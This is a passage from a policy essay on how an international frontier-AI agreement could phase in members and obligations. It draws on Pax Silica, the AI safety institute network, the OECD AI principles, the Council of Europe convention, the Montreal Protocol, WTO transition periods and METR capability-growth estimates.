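A frontier AI agreement could create a similar gap, even with no risk of invasion. Suppose that members ask a candidate to stop large training runs and promise to admit it later. The candidate starts falling behind its rivals immediately, while the members can delay its access to chips or inspection results for years. The candidate may respond by training as much as it can before the restrictions begin. Members should therefore provide some benefits from the day the candidate's duties begin. They should also agree on the terms among themselves before announcing that a state will join.

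### How Pax Silica has sorted its members

Pax Silica is the clearest example in AI of a group with several levels. The United States launched it in December 2025 to secure the supply of chips, minerals, energy and other inputs. Its founding declaration is non-binding. Seven countries signed it at the start, and 25 had signed by August 2026, according to *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* by ITIF, a technology think tank in Washington.

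| Text | Date | Signatories |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pax Silica Declaration, at launch | December 2025 | 7 |
| Pax Silica Declaration, after expansion | August 2026 | 25 |
| AI Opportunity Statement | June 2026 | 35 |
| San Francisco Declaration | November 2026 | 10 |

Some Pax Silica participants have not signed the declaration. Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* lists Taiwan, Canada, the EU and the OECD as the original guests. The EU became a signatory within about six months, when the Commission signed on its behalf, according to European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026). The Netherlands, home of the chip equipment maker ASML, attended the first summit but chose to remain a non-signatory partner despite American requests, according to Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* (2026). By June, The National's *US expands Pax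 Silica consortium's AI footprint* counted it as a member. Membership is hard to determine because signing creates no obligations, and published totals differ slightly in whether they include the Netherlands, Taiwan or the EU.

Guest status lets Taiwan join the discussions without anyone having to settle the dispute over its statehood. A binding agreement on chip supply might need a similar arrangement, perhaps a permanent one.

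The statement signed by 35 countries has a different purpose. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarizes it as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict AI regulation. Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge of Pax Silica, told the June summit that governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction". Signing the statement does not indicate that a country is preparing to accept limits on training.

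### Are the ten a core group?

The San Francisco Declaration came out of a "Founders Retreat" on 15 November 2026. The United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates signed it. These ten countries are the seven founders and the next three to sign the original declaration. Hudson Institute identifies Qatar and the Emirates as the eighth and ninth signatories of the original, and India followed in February. Sweden, the eleventh, and the countries that joined after it did not sign the San Francisco Declaration in November.

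The new text is more specific than the old one. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) reports that the ten signatories adopted a common framework for identifying sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure. They also called for stronger enforcement of national rules that protect both, and proposed five working groups, including one on supply chains and one on security. The State Department called the result "a working partnership with a common baseline".

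This looks like the beginning of a core. Pax Silica first added members quickly under a declaration with shallow commitments, and then its earliest members made deeper ones in a separate San Francisco text. That order avoids a problem in the seven-state example, where newcomers could vote to weaken the rules. The fifteen later signatories could not weaken the San Francisco text because they were not part of it. But they may feel that the declaration they signed has lost some of its value.

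Still, the ten have not done much yet. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) points out that their declaration leaves open how they will carry out the commitments. The State Department has announced plans to provide $250 million for a Pax Silica fund, but it isn't clear how much Congress has approved or the department has spent. It is also unclear whether the other signatories declined to sign in November, received no invitation, or may sign later. The original declaration had only seven signatories at first.

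The membership is odd for a core group meant to control AI supply chains. It includes Japan and South Korea, which have major chip industries, but not Taiwan or the Netherlands. The ten have early entry in common more than control of the bottlenecks. Pax Silica will have an inner tier if only the ten can join their working groups and those groups go on to set rules that other signatories must meet to receive chips or other benefits. If any signatory can take part, the November meeting was probably just a gathering of the countries that joined earliest.

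The benefits of signing are also uncertain. The Atlantic Council expects signatories to get help with buying American AI products, and the Elcano Royal Institute expects allies to be supplied before other customers in a shortage. But one of the main projects, a system for verifying and speeding up shipments, may not be limited to signatories. Bean writes in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* that it will start in Panama and may later extend to countries that have not signed, such as Indonesia. If those countries get the same service, the project gives them no reason to join. Bean supports the initiative but finds few tangible results so far.

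### Proposed tiers for the AI safety institutes

Governments have discussed tiers less openly in the international network of AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) lists the network's ten initial members as Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. In December 2025, after its first year, the network still had the same ten members. That month it dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

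*Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024), published before the network first met, proposed three levels of participation. Core members would be countries with an established institute or an equivalent body. They would vote, lead working groups and see everything the network shares, so they would need strong cybersecurity. Associate members would be countries whose government work on AI safety was just beginning. They would join working groups, contribute information and see some of the shared material. They could follow decisions but not vote. Observers, which could include other countries, international organizations, universities and companies, would give expert advice on particular projects.

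The proposal gives a country with a new program a fairly clear way to reach the higher tier, by building a capable institute. If applied strictly, it might have put some founders in the lower tier, because France, Kenya and Australia had not yet named an institute when the network was about to meet.

Adan and colleagues suggest that associate status could also suit countries that do substantial safety work but that core members distrust. For China, they propose admitting particular experts, university centers or research organizations as associates or observers. This could produce useful technical contact but would place no obligations on the Chinese government. Associate status would also cover both outsiders that lack an institute, which can set one up, and outsiders that members distrust, which have no obvious way to qualify. It would be more honest to give the distrusted group a separate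 status and say that it does not lead to a vote.

The proposal is more useful for deciding what each tier could safely receive. Institutes can share their testing software, their definitions of an incident and what they learned from setting up with almost anyone. Results that bear on national security, such as how well a model helps with cyberattacks, might go only to governments that already exchange intelligence. Companies may also refuse to let an institute test their models if they expect the results to be shared widely.

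### Telling a path from a permanent substitute

The terms of a status are a better guide than its name to whether full membership will follow. Timor-Leste and Papua New Guinea both became ASEAN observers, but Timor-Leste became a full member within three years, while Papua New Guinea is still waiting to join after fifty.

A path to full membership needs conditions that the applicant can meet by its own efforts. Timor-Leste's roadmap listed what it still had to do. BRICS partners have no comparable list, so they cannot tell whether they are making progress. Conditions alone are not enough, however. When North Macedonia sought to join NATO and the EU, its neighbors raised demands unrelated to its reforms. Members therefore also need a date by which they must vote, even if they may reject the applicant.

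The rights and duties should increase together, as they would for the provisional member described earlier. If all the duties come early and all the rights come with membership, the existing members already have most of what they want and little reason to finish the process. Turkey's customs union has some of this problem. Partners that are given nearly every benefit of membership, on the other hand, have no reason to take on the remaining duties.

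A permanent partner status for sharing incident reports would do little harm. Some states will never have an institute worth consulting but could still report failures on their territory and receive warnings. Members should call this status permanent, as ASEAN in effect does with its dialogue partners.

A limit on training leaves less room for partner status. A partner that can train frontier models but has not accepted the ceiling enjoys privileges without being bound by the limit, and each year in that position gives it more chips and less reason to join. Such a state should first meet the conditions already suggested for provisional members, whatever its status is called. If the members then put off the vote on full membership, the candidate should be free to suspend its own obligations, so that delay would harm the members too.

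## Using non-binding AI principles as a first step

Endorsing a non-binding text requires even less of a state than partner status does. An adherent is a state that endorses such a text without belonging to the organization that issued it. The hope is that a government that has accepted non-binding principles will later find it easier to accept binding rules. The main example in AI is the OECD's AI Principles, adopted in May 2019. Enough states have endorsed them to allow a rough test of this idea.

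### What an adherent takes on

The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) invites all other states to adhere. A government normally applies by letter, without the long committee reviews that applicants for OECD membership go through. It agrees to promote the Recommendation's five principles, on matters such as human rights, transparency and safety, and to follow five recommendations on national policy and international cooperation.

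The OECD calls its AI principles a political commitment, with "an expectation that Adherents will do their best" to implement them. The passage closest to frontier AI says that people should be able to override, repair or shut down systems that risk causing undue harm. The principles set no limit on training and provide for no inspections, so a state could train the largest models in the world and adhere without changing anything. An OECD committee must report on implementation within five years of the 2024 revision and at least once a decade after that.

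According to AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), six non-members endorsed the principles at the start: Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania. All six were trying to join the OECD at the time, and Colombia and Costa Rica have since succeeded. Applicants have to measure themselves against OECD instruments anyway, so endorsing the principles early was an easy way to show good intentions.

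The OECD (2024) reported that eight non-members had adhered by December 2023. Saudi Arabia's adherence in June 2025 brought the number to ten, according to Saudi Gazette's *In a boost with global standard, Saudi Arabia joins OECD Recommendation* (2025). With the OECD's 38 members, that makes 48 states. It is unclear which state is the tenth non-member.

### A place in the Global Partnership on AI

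The most concrete benefit of adhering is the chance to join the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), which merged with the OECD's own AI work in July 2024. GPAI has 46 member countries plus the EU, according to the OECD's *About the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)*. A new member must adhere to the AI Principles, show that it promotes responsible AI grounded in human rights, be able to nominate competent experts, and pay €20,000 a year. Existing members decide on applications by consensus.

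GPAI's members take part as equals. They meet twice a year to approve the work program, endorse policy papers and vote on new members. An applicant may be invited to meetings while they consider its application. Membership gives a government contacts and some influence over research, but GPAI makes no binding rules.

Saudi Arabia joined in February 2026, eight months after adhering. Its admission suggests that members don't apply the human rights condition very strictly. But adherence doesn't guarantee membership, and Egypt, Peru, Romania and Ukraine have all adhered without becoming members. India, Senegal and Serbia are members even though they weren't on the 2023 list of adherents, because they already belonged at the time of the merger.

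### The Hiroshima Process Friends Group

The Hiroshima Process deals more directly with frontier AI. The G7 countries began it in 2023 under Japan's presidency and agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for organizations that develop the most advanced AI systems. The code covers testing before release, model security and incident reporting. In May 2024, Japan launched a Friends Group of 49 countries and regions that support the process.

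The code's duties fall on developers, so a government with no developers in its country has little to do once it has joined. It probably benefits mainly from contact with the other governments. For example, the head of Norway's delegation to a Friends Group meeting in Tokyo also attended a business roundtable on industrial AI there, and Norway and Japan continued that discussion in Oslo, according to the Norwegian Government's *Japanese/Norwegian B2B conference on industrial AI*.

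### The binding convention on offer

A state that wants to go beyond non-binding principles can consider joining the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, the first binding international treaty on AI. It opened for signature in September 2024 to the Council's 46 members, the EU and eleven non-member states that had helped negotiate it, including Argentina, Peru and the United States. Other states must wait until the convention is in force, and will then need an invitation to which every party consents, as under the Budapest Convention.

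Twenty states and the EU had signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI by late October 2026, according to the Dutch government's treaty database (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*). Only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May 2026. The convention was not yet in force, because it needs five ratifications, including at least three from members of the Council of Europe. The EU's ratification counts toward the five but not the three, because the EU is not a member of the Council.

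No EU country has signed separately, because the EU acts for all of them here. The three ratifications will therefore almost certainly have to come from the Council's 19 non-EU members. Fifteen of them have signed, including Britain, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine.

The convention requires parties to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when public authorities use AI. For private companies, it lets each party choose between applying the convention's principles and taking "other appropriate measures". Norway chose the principles, Ukraine chose other measures, and the EU will rely on its AI Act. Parties need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security, and it does not cover national defense. It also exempts most research and development on systems not yet available for use.

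That last exemption matters most, because it covers most of what happens during a frontier training run. The convention does not limit computing power or give anyone the right to inspect a data center. A state that moves from the OECD's principles to this convention accepts legal duties, but they would hardly affect how it builds frontier models.

### How many adherents moved on

Nine of the ten non-member adherents can be identified and compared with the convention's signatories:

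| Adherent outside the OECD | GPAI member | Able to sign the convention so far | Position in late October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Argentina | Yes | Yes | Not signed |
| Brazil | Yes | No | Not signed |
| Egypt | No | No | Not signed |
| Malta | Yes | Yes | Covered by the EU's ratification |
| Peru | No | Yes | Not signed |
| Romania | No | Yes | Covered by the EU's ratification |
| Saudi Arabia | Yes | No | Not signed |
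| Singapore | Yes | No | Not signed |
| Ukraine | No | Yes | Signed May 2025, not ratified |

Only one of the nine adherents, Ukraine, has signed in its own right. If the tenth adherent has also signed, the share is two in ten. Counting Malta and Romania raises it to three in nine, but the EU signed on behalf of all 27 of its members, most of which also belong to the OECD.

These figures make the principles look somewhat worse than they should, because four of the nine countries could not have signed. Of the other five, one signed, two are covered by the EU, and Argentina and Peru have done nothing for two years, though they helped negotiate the text.

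The list of signatories gives less support to the idea that non-binding principles are a first step toward a treaty. Twelve of the states that signed the convention are outside the OECD, among them Albania, Armenia, Georgia and Uruguay. Ukraine is the only one of them known to have adhered to the AI Principles, so at least ten of the twelve apparently signed the treaty without adhering to the principles first, though a few may have adhered since the last count in June 2025. Eleven of the twelve belong to the Council of Europe, which wrote the treaty, and the twelfth, Uruguay, took part in the negotiations. Belonging to the Council of Europe or helping to negotiate the treaty predicts signature much better than having endorsed the OECD's principles.

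Even a high share would have proved little. A government that favors international rules on AI will tend to endorse the principles and also sign the treaty, and it would have signed the treaty even if the principles had never existed. Ukraine wants to join the EU and is adapting its laws to European ones, which is reason enough to do both. One could test whether adherence had an effect by comparing states that were equally willing at the start, only some of which adhered, or by asking whether the officials who carried out the principles later pushed for the treaty. Five eligible states are too few for the first method, and I know of nobody who has tried the second.

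### How the OECD's rules on bribery became binding

Non-binding rules sometimes become binding. In May 1994 the OECD recommended that its members act against companies that bribe foreign officials, but left them to decide how. In December 1997 the members signed the Anti-Bribery Convention, which obliged them to make such bribery a crime. Five non-members also signed it, including Argentina and Brazil.

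The pressure came mainly from the United States, which had outlawed foreign bribery by its own companies in 1977. Most other countries still allowed it, and in some, including Germany and France, companies could deduct the bribes from their taxes. American companies complained that they were losing contracts to competitors who paid. In 1988 Congress told the government to seek similar rules from the other OECD members. Corruption scandals in Europe in the early 1990s and campaigning by the new organization Transparency International made it embarrassing to defend allowing foreign bribery.

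The 1994 recommendation on foreign bribery helped by creating a routine in which a working group followed what members were doing and worked out what a common criminal offense would have to contain. In 1996 the OECD told members to reconsider tax deductions for bribes, and in May 1997 ministers set the end of that year as the deadline for finishing a treaty. But hardly any member had followed the American example of criminalizing foreign bribery by then, so it's difficult to argue that governments had grown used to complying. They were reluctant to restrain their own companies while companies from other countries went on paying bribes. The convention dealt with this by taking effect only after ratification by five of the ten largest exporting countries, together accounting for at least 60% of the ten's exports.

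An AI agreement would need a government that, like the United States in 1994, is already bound by its own strict law and eager for its competitors to be bound too. The EU comes closest, because its AI Act imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models. The American government currently wants the opposite, and in June it used Pax Silica to gather signatures against strict regulation. If it ever limited AI training at home, American companies would complain that foreign rivals were free to do what they could not, as they did about bribery.

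### The September 2026 call for control

The newest non-binding text is more ambitious. On 21 September 2026, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, published an appeal to keep the most advanced AI under human control. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) gives the full text and lists the 22 leaders who first signed it. They came from 20 countries and the European Commission, and included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a day later the signatories came from 21 countries and the Commission.

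The original list did not include the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan or India. The signatories therefore govern only a small part of frontier development. The call remains open to other leaders.

It asks companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment and to give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. It asks governments to coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents. Finally, it asks UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds. The leaders did not say what the thresholds should be, what states would have to do after meeting, who could join the institution, or whether it could order anyone to stop.

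*Hard kritikk mot Støres KI-opprop* (Eriksen, 2026) reports that Norwegian experts called the appeal toothless and that the AI professor Morten Goodwin said it had no real power. Their criticism is true of the text, but verification and capability thresholds are much closer to what a frontier agreement would need than anything in the OECD's principles.

Seven weeks later, on 9 November, a smaller group of six governments signed a more detailed declaration in Paris, published as the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). Five of them (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway) had joined the September call at its launch, and the sixth was France. Ten companies also signed, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, but not Google or any Chinese developer. The signatories promised a common framework for evaluating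 frontier models, and agreed to publish their non-sensitive findings in a standard format and set up a shared public repository.

Within two months, a quarter of the countries that launched the September call had accepted more specific commitments. The same caution applies as with Ukraine, since these may simply have been the keenest governments. The Paris declaration is also still a political promise, and it will be easier to judge once the repository exists and outsiders can see who has contributed to it.

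### Do soft commitments build habits or replace binding rules?

The best evidence that non-binding texts prepare the way for binding ones is their shared vocabulary. The OECD revised its definition of an AI system in November 2023, and the drafters of both the Council of Europe's convention and the EU's AI Act adopted very similar wording. Agreeing on terms early would also save time in negotiating a treaty on incident reports, which depend on shared definitions. Non-binding texts are also quick to change. Wyckoff (2025), in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, argues that only networked and distributed forms of governance can keep up with AI, and proposes expanding existing arrangements instead of consolidating them.

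Evidence that governments have acquired new habits is weaker. The OECD concluded in 2024 that adherents were implementing its principles, but it was assessing its own work, and many adherents would probably have adopted similar policies anyway. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) finds that states keep the decisive role in setting, negotiating and carrying out soft commitments, even where companies and civil society take part. If a government decides for itself what a commitment requires, it can comply without doing anything difficult.

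The opposite worry is that a non-binding text replaces a treaty, because leaders can point to their signature when voters ask what they have done. This is hard to test, since nobody can observe the treaty that would otherwise have existed. The bribery case is evidence against this as a general rule. American companies kept losing contracts after 1994, so the recommendation did not satisfy the American government, which had asked for it. Substitution seems more likely in AI, because the harm a treaty is meant to prevent may not be visible until late, and a government could relieve mild public pressure with a declaration.

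Voluntary principles on joint testing and incident reporting are useful even if no treaty follows. A voluntary ceiling on training would be much less useful, because a state could endorse it and gain a reputation for restraint while still training above the limit.

Founders who want a non-binding text to lead to a treaty could follow the OECD's 1997 decision and include a date for negotiating the treaty in the text. They could also publish an annual account of what every adherent has done. Any adherent that has not begun to ratify within, say, two years could lose its seat at meetings until it does.

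## Phasing in obligations for latecomers

A state may be willing to join a binding treaty but unable to meet all its duties right away. The drafters can give it a grace period, a fixed time during which it may delay some of those duties. The Montreal Protocol's grace period is the best-known success, but the protocol also provided money to states that joined and restricted trade with those that didn't.

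### Ten more years to give up CFCs

In 1987 rich countries used most of the world's CFCs, in refrigerators, foams and spray cans. Developing countries used little and expected to need more. The Montreal Protocol at first required parties to freeze their consumption and then halve it by the late 1990s. The original text of *Article 5*, published by the UN's environment program, let a developing country delay these steps by ten years if it consumed less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year and stayed below that limit during the delay.

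The limit was very generous to populous countries. At their 1990 populations, China could have used about 340,000 tonnes a year and India about 260,000, together more than half of what the world used in 1986. China never came close, averaging about 58,000 tonnes a year in 1995–97, or a sixth of its allowance, but nobody could be sure of that in advance.

In 1990 the parties decided to end CFC use, and later set a 1996 deadline for rich countries. Developing countries had to freeze their use in 1999, halve it by 2005 and stop by 2010. Existing parties could become eligible for the delay only until 1 January 1999, under the amended article, also published by UNEP.

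### How money and trade brought in China and India

The delay alone did not persuade China or India, which both wanted help paying to switch to other chemicals. In London in June 1990, the parties agreed to set up the Multilateral Fund, paid for by rich countries. It would have $160 million for 1991–93, and up to $80 million more, meant mainly for China and India, if additional countries joined. China acceded in June 1991 and India in June 1992.

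The fund pays the extra costs of complying, such as converting a refrigerator factory. Rich and developing countries each hold seven of the 14 seats on its executive committee, and a decision by vote needs a majority of each group. The committee refused to pay for converting CFC factories built after July 1995, so that no state could build one in order to be paid to close it.

At the same time, the protocol restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Under Article 4 (NUS Centre for International Law, *1987 Montreal Protocol*, 2019), parties stopped importing CFCs from non-parties in 1990 and stopped exporting CFCs to them in 1993. That year they also began refusing imports from non-parties of products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators and air conditioners. A country that hoped to export refrigerators would therefore lose many customers by staying out. The parties could exempt a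 non-party that complied with the limits, and a similar exemption would suit Taiwan in an agreement on AI chips.

An example with invented numbers shows how the three measures can work together. Suppose giving up CFCs immediately would cost a country 100, but a ten-year delay would reduce this to 50 because substitutes get cheaper. The fund pays 40, and trade restrictions would cost the country 20 if it stayed out. With all three measures, joining costs 10 and staying out costs 20, so the country joins. If the drafters drop any one measure, joining costs more than staying out.

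The effects of the fund and the trade restrictions are hard to separate. China and India joined soon after the parties created the fund, which suggests that money was decisive, but the trade restrictions were starting to take effect in the same years. India probably had less to fear from the restrictions than China did, because it sold much of its output at home.

In 1999 the fund agreed to pay China $150 million and India $82 million to close their CFC production. It paid in installments that depended on verified cuts. China ended its production in July 2007 and India in August 2008, both ahead of the 2010 deadline.

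### Four timetables under the Kigali Amendment

Many factories replaced CFCs with HFCs (hydrofluorocarbons), which do not damage the ozone layer but are strong greenhouse gases. The parties adopted the Kigali Amendment in October 2016 to reduce them, and it took effect in 2019. It divides countries into four groups:

| Group | Years that set the baseline | First limit | Final limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
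| Most rich countries | 2011–13 | 10% cut in 2019 | 85% cut by 2036 |
| Russia, Belarus and three Central Asian states | 2011–13 | 5% cut in 2020 | 85% cut by 2036 |
| Most developing countries, including China | 2020–22 | Freeze in 2024 | 80% cut by 2045 |
| India, Pakistan, Iran, Iraq and six Gulf states | 2024–26 | Freeze in 2028 | 85% cut by 2047 |

The baseline also includes an allowance for HCFCs, an older group of substitutes. The allowance is 15% of the HCFC baseline for most rich countries, according to the UK government's *Kigali Amendment* (2024), and 65% for developing countries.

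The later baselines are flawed because a country that uses more HFCs in those years gets a higher limit. India's baseline period was still running in December 2026, ten years after the amendment's adoption. An AI agreement that based each latecomer's chip allowance on its future holdings would encourage latecomers to buy chips quickly, so it would be safer to use their holdings at a date before the negotiations.

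### Smuggling and the illegal CFC-11 from eastern China

While rich countries were ending production of CFCs, developing countries could still make them legally. Smugglers exploited this in the 1990s, often by labeling new CFCs as recycled. The parties responded in 1997 by requiring licenses for imports and exports, but by then the black market was well established.

A more serious violation began after the grace period ended. In May 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and colleagues reported that the amount of CFC-11 in the air was falling more slowly than expected. Annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes since 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production. The pattern of the measurements suggested that the new emissions came from East Asia.

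The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then contacted Chinese foam manufacturers. Eighteen companies admitted using CFC-11, mainly because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues used air measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China, especially the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Emissions from the region were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–17 than in 2008–12, which accounted for at least 40 to 60% of the global rise.

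China inspected foam makers, closed illegal plants and prosecuted offenders. By 2019 emissions from eastern China had returned to about their pre-2013 level. The protocol's members can reasonably call this a success, but the violation had lasted around five years before anyone published evidence of it. The fund had paid to close China's known factories, and checking those factories could not reveal secret ones. The members were also lucky that CFC-11 drifts across borders, where foreign scientists can measure it, whereas a secret training run leaves no such trace in the air.

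### A WTO delay that keeps getting longer

The WTO's agreement on intellectual property, known as TRIPS, took effect in January 1995. It gave the least developed countries, a UN category of the poorest states, until the start of 2006 to apply most of its rules. Members later extended the period to July 2013 and then to July 2021, as Third World Network recounts. In June 2021 the Council for TRIPS extended it again, to July 2034 (*Extension of the Transition Period under Article 66.1*, 2021). The delay has grown from 11 years to more than 39. A separate delay for pharmaceutical patents runs to 2033, according to Intellectual Property Watch's *LDC Pharma IP Waiver Until 2033 Approved By WTO TRIPS Council* (2015).

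In 2020 the poorest members had asked for a longer delay, which would last as long as a country remained in the category, plus 12 years. The membership refused, and a country still loses the delay when it leaves the category.

The extensions were defensible in part, because these countries account for a tiny share of world trade and strict patent rules might do them more harm than good. But the original deadline evidently did not get them ready. In 2005 the members asked each of them to report by 2008 what help it needed, and only a minority had reported as the next deadline approached. Refusing an extension would have put dozens of governments in breach at once, which nobody wanted. Drafters should expect the same pressure whenever many members share a deadline and have had little help meeting it.

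### Letting states set their own timetables

The WTO's Trade Facilitation Agreement, in force since February 2017, simplifies customs procedures. Freight News' *Members discuss proposals under 2026 review of Trade Facilitation Agreement* (2026) describes it as the first WTO agreement to let developing countries set their own schedules. Each sorts the agreement's measures into three categories:

- Category A measures, which it applies at once, or within a year if it is among the least developed;
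- Category B measures, which it applies after a delay that it chooses;
- Category C measures, which it applies after a delay and once it has received help to build the necessary capacity.

The members finished a review of the agreement on 4 December 2026. By then they had reported carrying out 89.6% of their commitments, up from 71.6% at the end of 2021, according to the WTO's *Members finish review of Trade Facilitation Agreement, agree steps to boost implementation* (2026). The rate for the least developed countries rose from 34.2% to 72.3%. Of the WTO's 166 members, 162 had ratified the agreement. Twenty-three members applied 159 measures earlier than they had promised, and 13 used their own money for 41 measures that were supposed to wait for assistance.

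These rates rely on governments' own reports, so real performance may be worse. Harder reforms also lag, including single windows, where traders submit all their border documents in one place. Freight News' *Members advance work on 2026 review of Trade Facilitation Agreement* (2026) reports that members had made 364 requests for more time by February 2026, three quarters of them for Category C measures. Samoa's schedule for duties that depend on assistance runs to December 2040, according to the WTO (2026).

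If donors don't pay, a state with Category C duties has a good excuse to do nothing. In October 2026, several groups of developing countries worried about the future of the fund that helps them, according to the WTO's *Trade Facilitation Committee advances TFA review and discusses implementation support* (2026). The Montreal Protocol faced the same problem because it accepts that developing countries' ability to comply depends on the promised money. But it kept fixed dates for everyone, and rich countries have replenished its fund every three years, including $965 million for 2024–26.

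Still, the customs agreement has done better than TRIPS at getting poor countries to meet their obligations. Part of the reason may be that faster customs clearance benefits the country that introduces it, while stricter patents often benefit foreign companies.

### Does promising assistance attract more members?

Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues, in *Is There a ‘Depth versus Participation’ Dilemma in International Cooperation?*, studied 212 global environmental treaties and protocols from 1950 to 2006. They coded each text for features such as numerical targets, monitoring, enforcement and assistance. They used a negative binomial regression, which suits counts that vary widely, to relate these features to the number of states that had ratified by 2006. The model controlled for how long each treaty had been open and what kind of problem it dealt with.

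| Feature of the treaty | Associated difference in ratifications |
| --- | --- |
| Assistance for any member | 81% more |
| Assistance for developing countries only | 446% more |
| Numerical targets | 13% fewer, not statistically significant |
| Monitoring | 9% more, not statistically significant |
| Enforcement | 1% more, not statistically significant |

A treaty with assistance for developing countries had about five and a half times as many ratifications as a similar treaty without it. The model predicted 171 ratifications for the Montreal Protocol, which had 164.

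The 446% figure probably overstates the effect of assistance. Only about 12% of the treaties offered aid to developing countries, and these included well-known treaties on climate and desertification that governments wanted almost everyone to join. Negotiators may have added money because they were already aiming for universal membership. Bernauer and colleagues also acknowledge that the toughest problems may never produce a treaty, so the lack of any clear effect from targets and enforcement doesn't show that deeper commitments don't discourage states from joining. The study also counts every ratification equally, which is a problem for AI because assistance might attract a hundred states with no large data centers but not the one state whose membership matters.

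### What a delay would mean at AI's current pace

A ten-year delay was tolerable for CFCs because each extra tonne did a limited and fairly predictable amount of harm. AI systems change too quickly for a delay that long. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, estimate that the time horizons of AI models (the length of tasks they can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people) double about every 3.6 months (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026).

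A time horizon measures task difficulty. Researchers time skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and give the same tasks to a model. They fit a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the time a person needs. The 50% horizon is the task length at which that chance is one half. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon isn't how long the model can work alone, and that a model usually finishes such a task several times faster than a person.

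If the horizon doubles every *d* months, a delay of *t* months multiplies it by 2^(t/d). The table compares the current estimate with a doubling time of seven months, the slower end of the long-run trend that METR (2026) gave in January:

| Length of delay | Growth if it doubles every 3.6 months | Growth if it doubles every 7 months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 month | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |
| 6 months | 3.2 times | 1.8 times |
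| 1 year | 10 times | 3.3 times |
| 2 years | 100 times | 11 times |
| 10 years | 10 billion times | 145,000 times |

At the current rate, the time horizon of the best public models would double about 33 times in ten years. It is now up to 27 hours, so it would reach the equivalent of well over 100 million years of one person's full-time work. This extrapolation should not be taken as a forecast, but it shows that drafters cannot know what they would be exempting.

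The trend may not continue, for several reasons. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Horizons also differ greatly between kinds of work, and METR found them 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve using a computer by sight. Models remain weaker where success is hard to check. When METR had them design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

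In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues from company data that progress is much slower on real work than on METR's tasks. At 80% reliability, time horizons extrapolated from METR's tasks were 33 times longer than the one OpenAI reported for its own research. If that gap stayed constant, it would equal five doublings, or about 18 months at the current pace, and a ten-year delay would look no better. But Naam finds that the gap is growing, which would mean that the doubling time measured on METR's tasks is too short for real work.

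Other evidence supports the estimate or suggests it is too slow. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, and the doubling time changed by less than 10%. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, probably in large part because AI was doing some of the research. I would not rely on any of these rates for more than a year or two. Even the slower rate in the table more than triples the time horizon in a year, which is enough to rule out a long exemption from a training limit.

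### Which duties can wait?

Gilligan's argument that members can take on different duties helps here, but only with duties whose delay does little harm to the others. The periods below are illustrative:

| Duty | Possible delay | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Setting up and staffing a national agency | 18 months | Inspectors from other members can do the work meanwhile |
| Passing a permanent law | 1 year | The government can use temporary orders, if its constitution allows them |
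| Paying full dues | 5 years | Richer members can cover the difference |
| Sending experts to joint testing | 3 years | Others can run the tests |
| Filing incident reports in the full common format | 1 year | A short warning is enough at first |
| Warning members of serious incidents | None | A late warning may be useless |
| Keeping to the training limit | None | One large run could defeat the agreement |
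| Declaring large data centers and admitting inspectors | None | Members could not otherwise check the limit |
| Stopping the resale of chips to non-parties | None | Smugglers would use the exempt state, as they did with CFCs |

An applicant must already be able to meet the duties in the last four rows when it joins.

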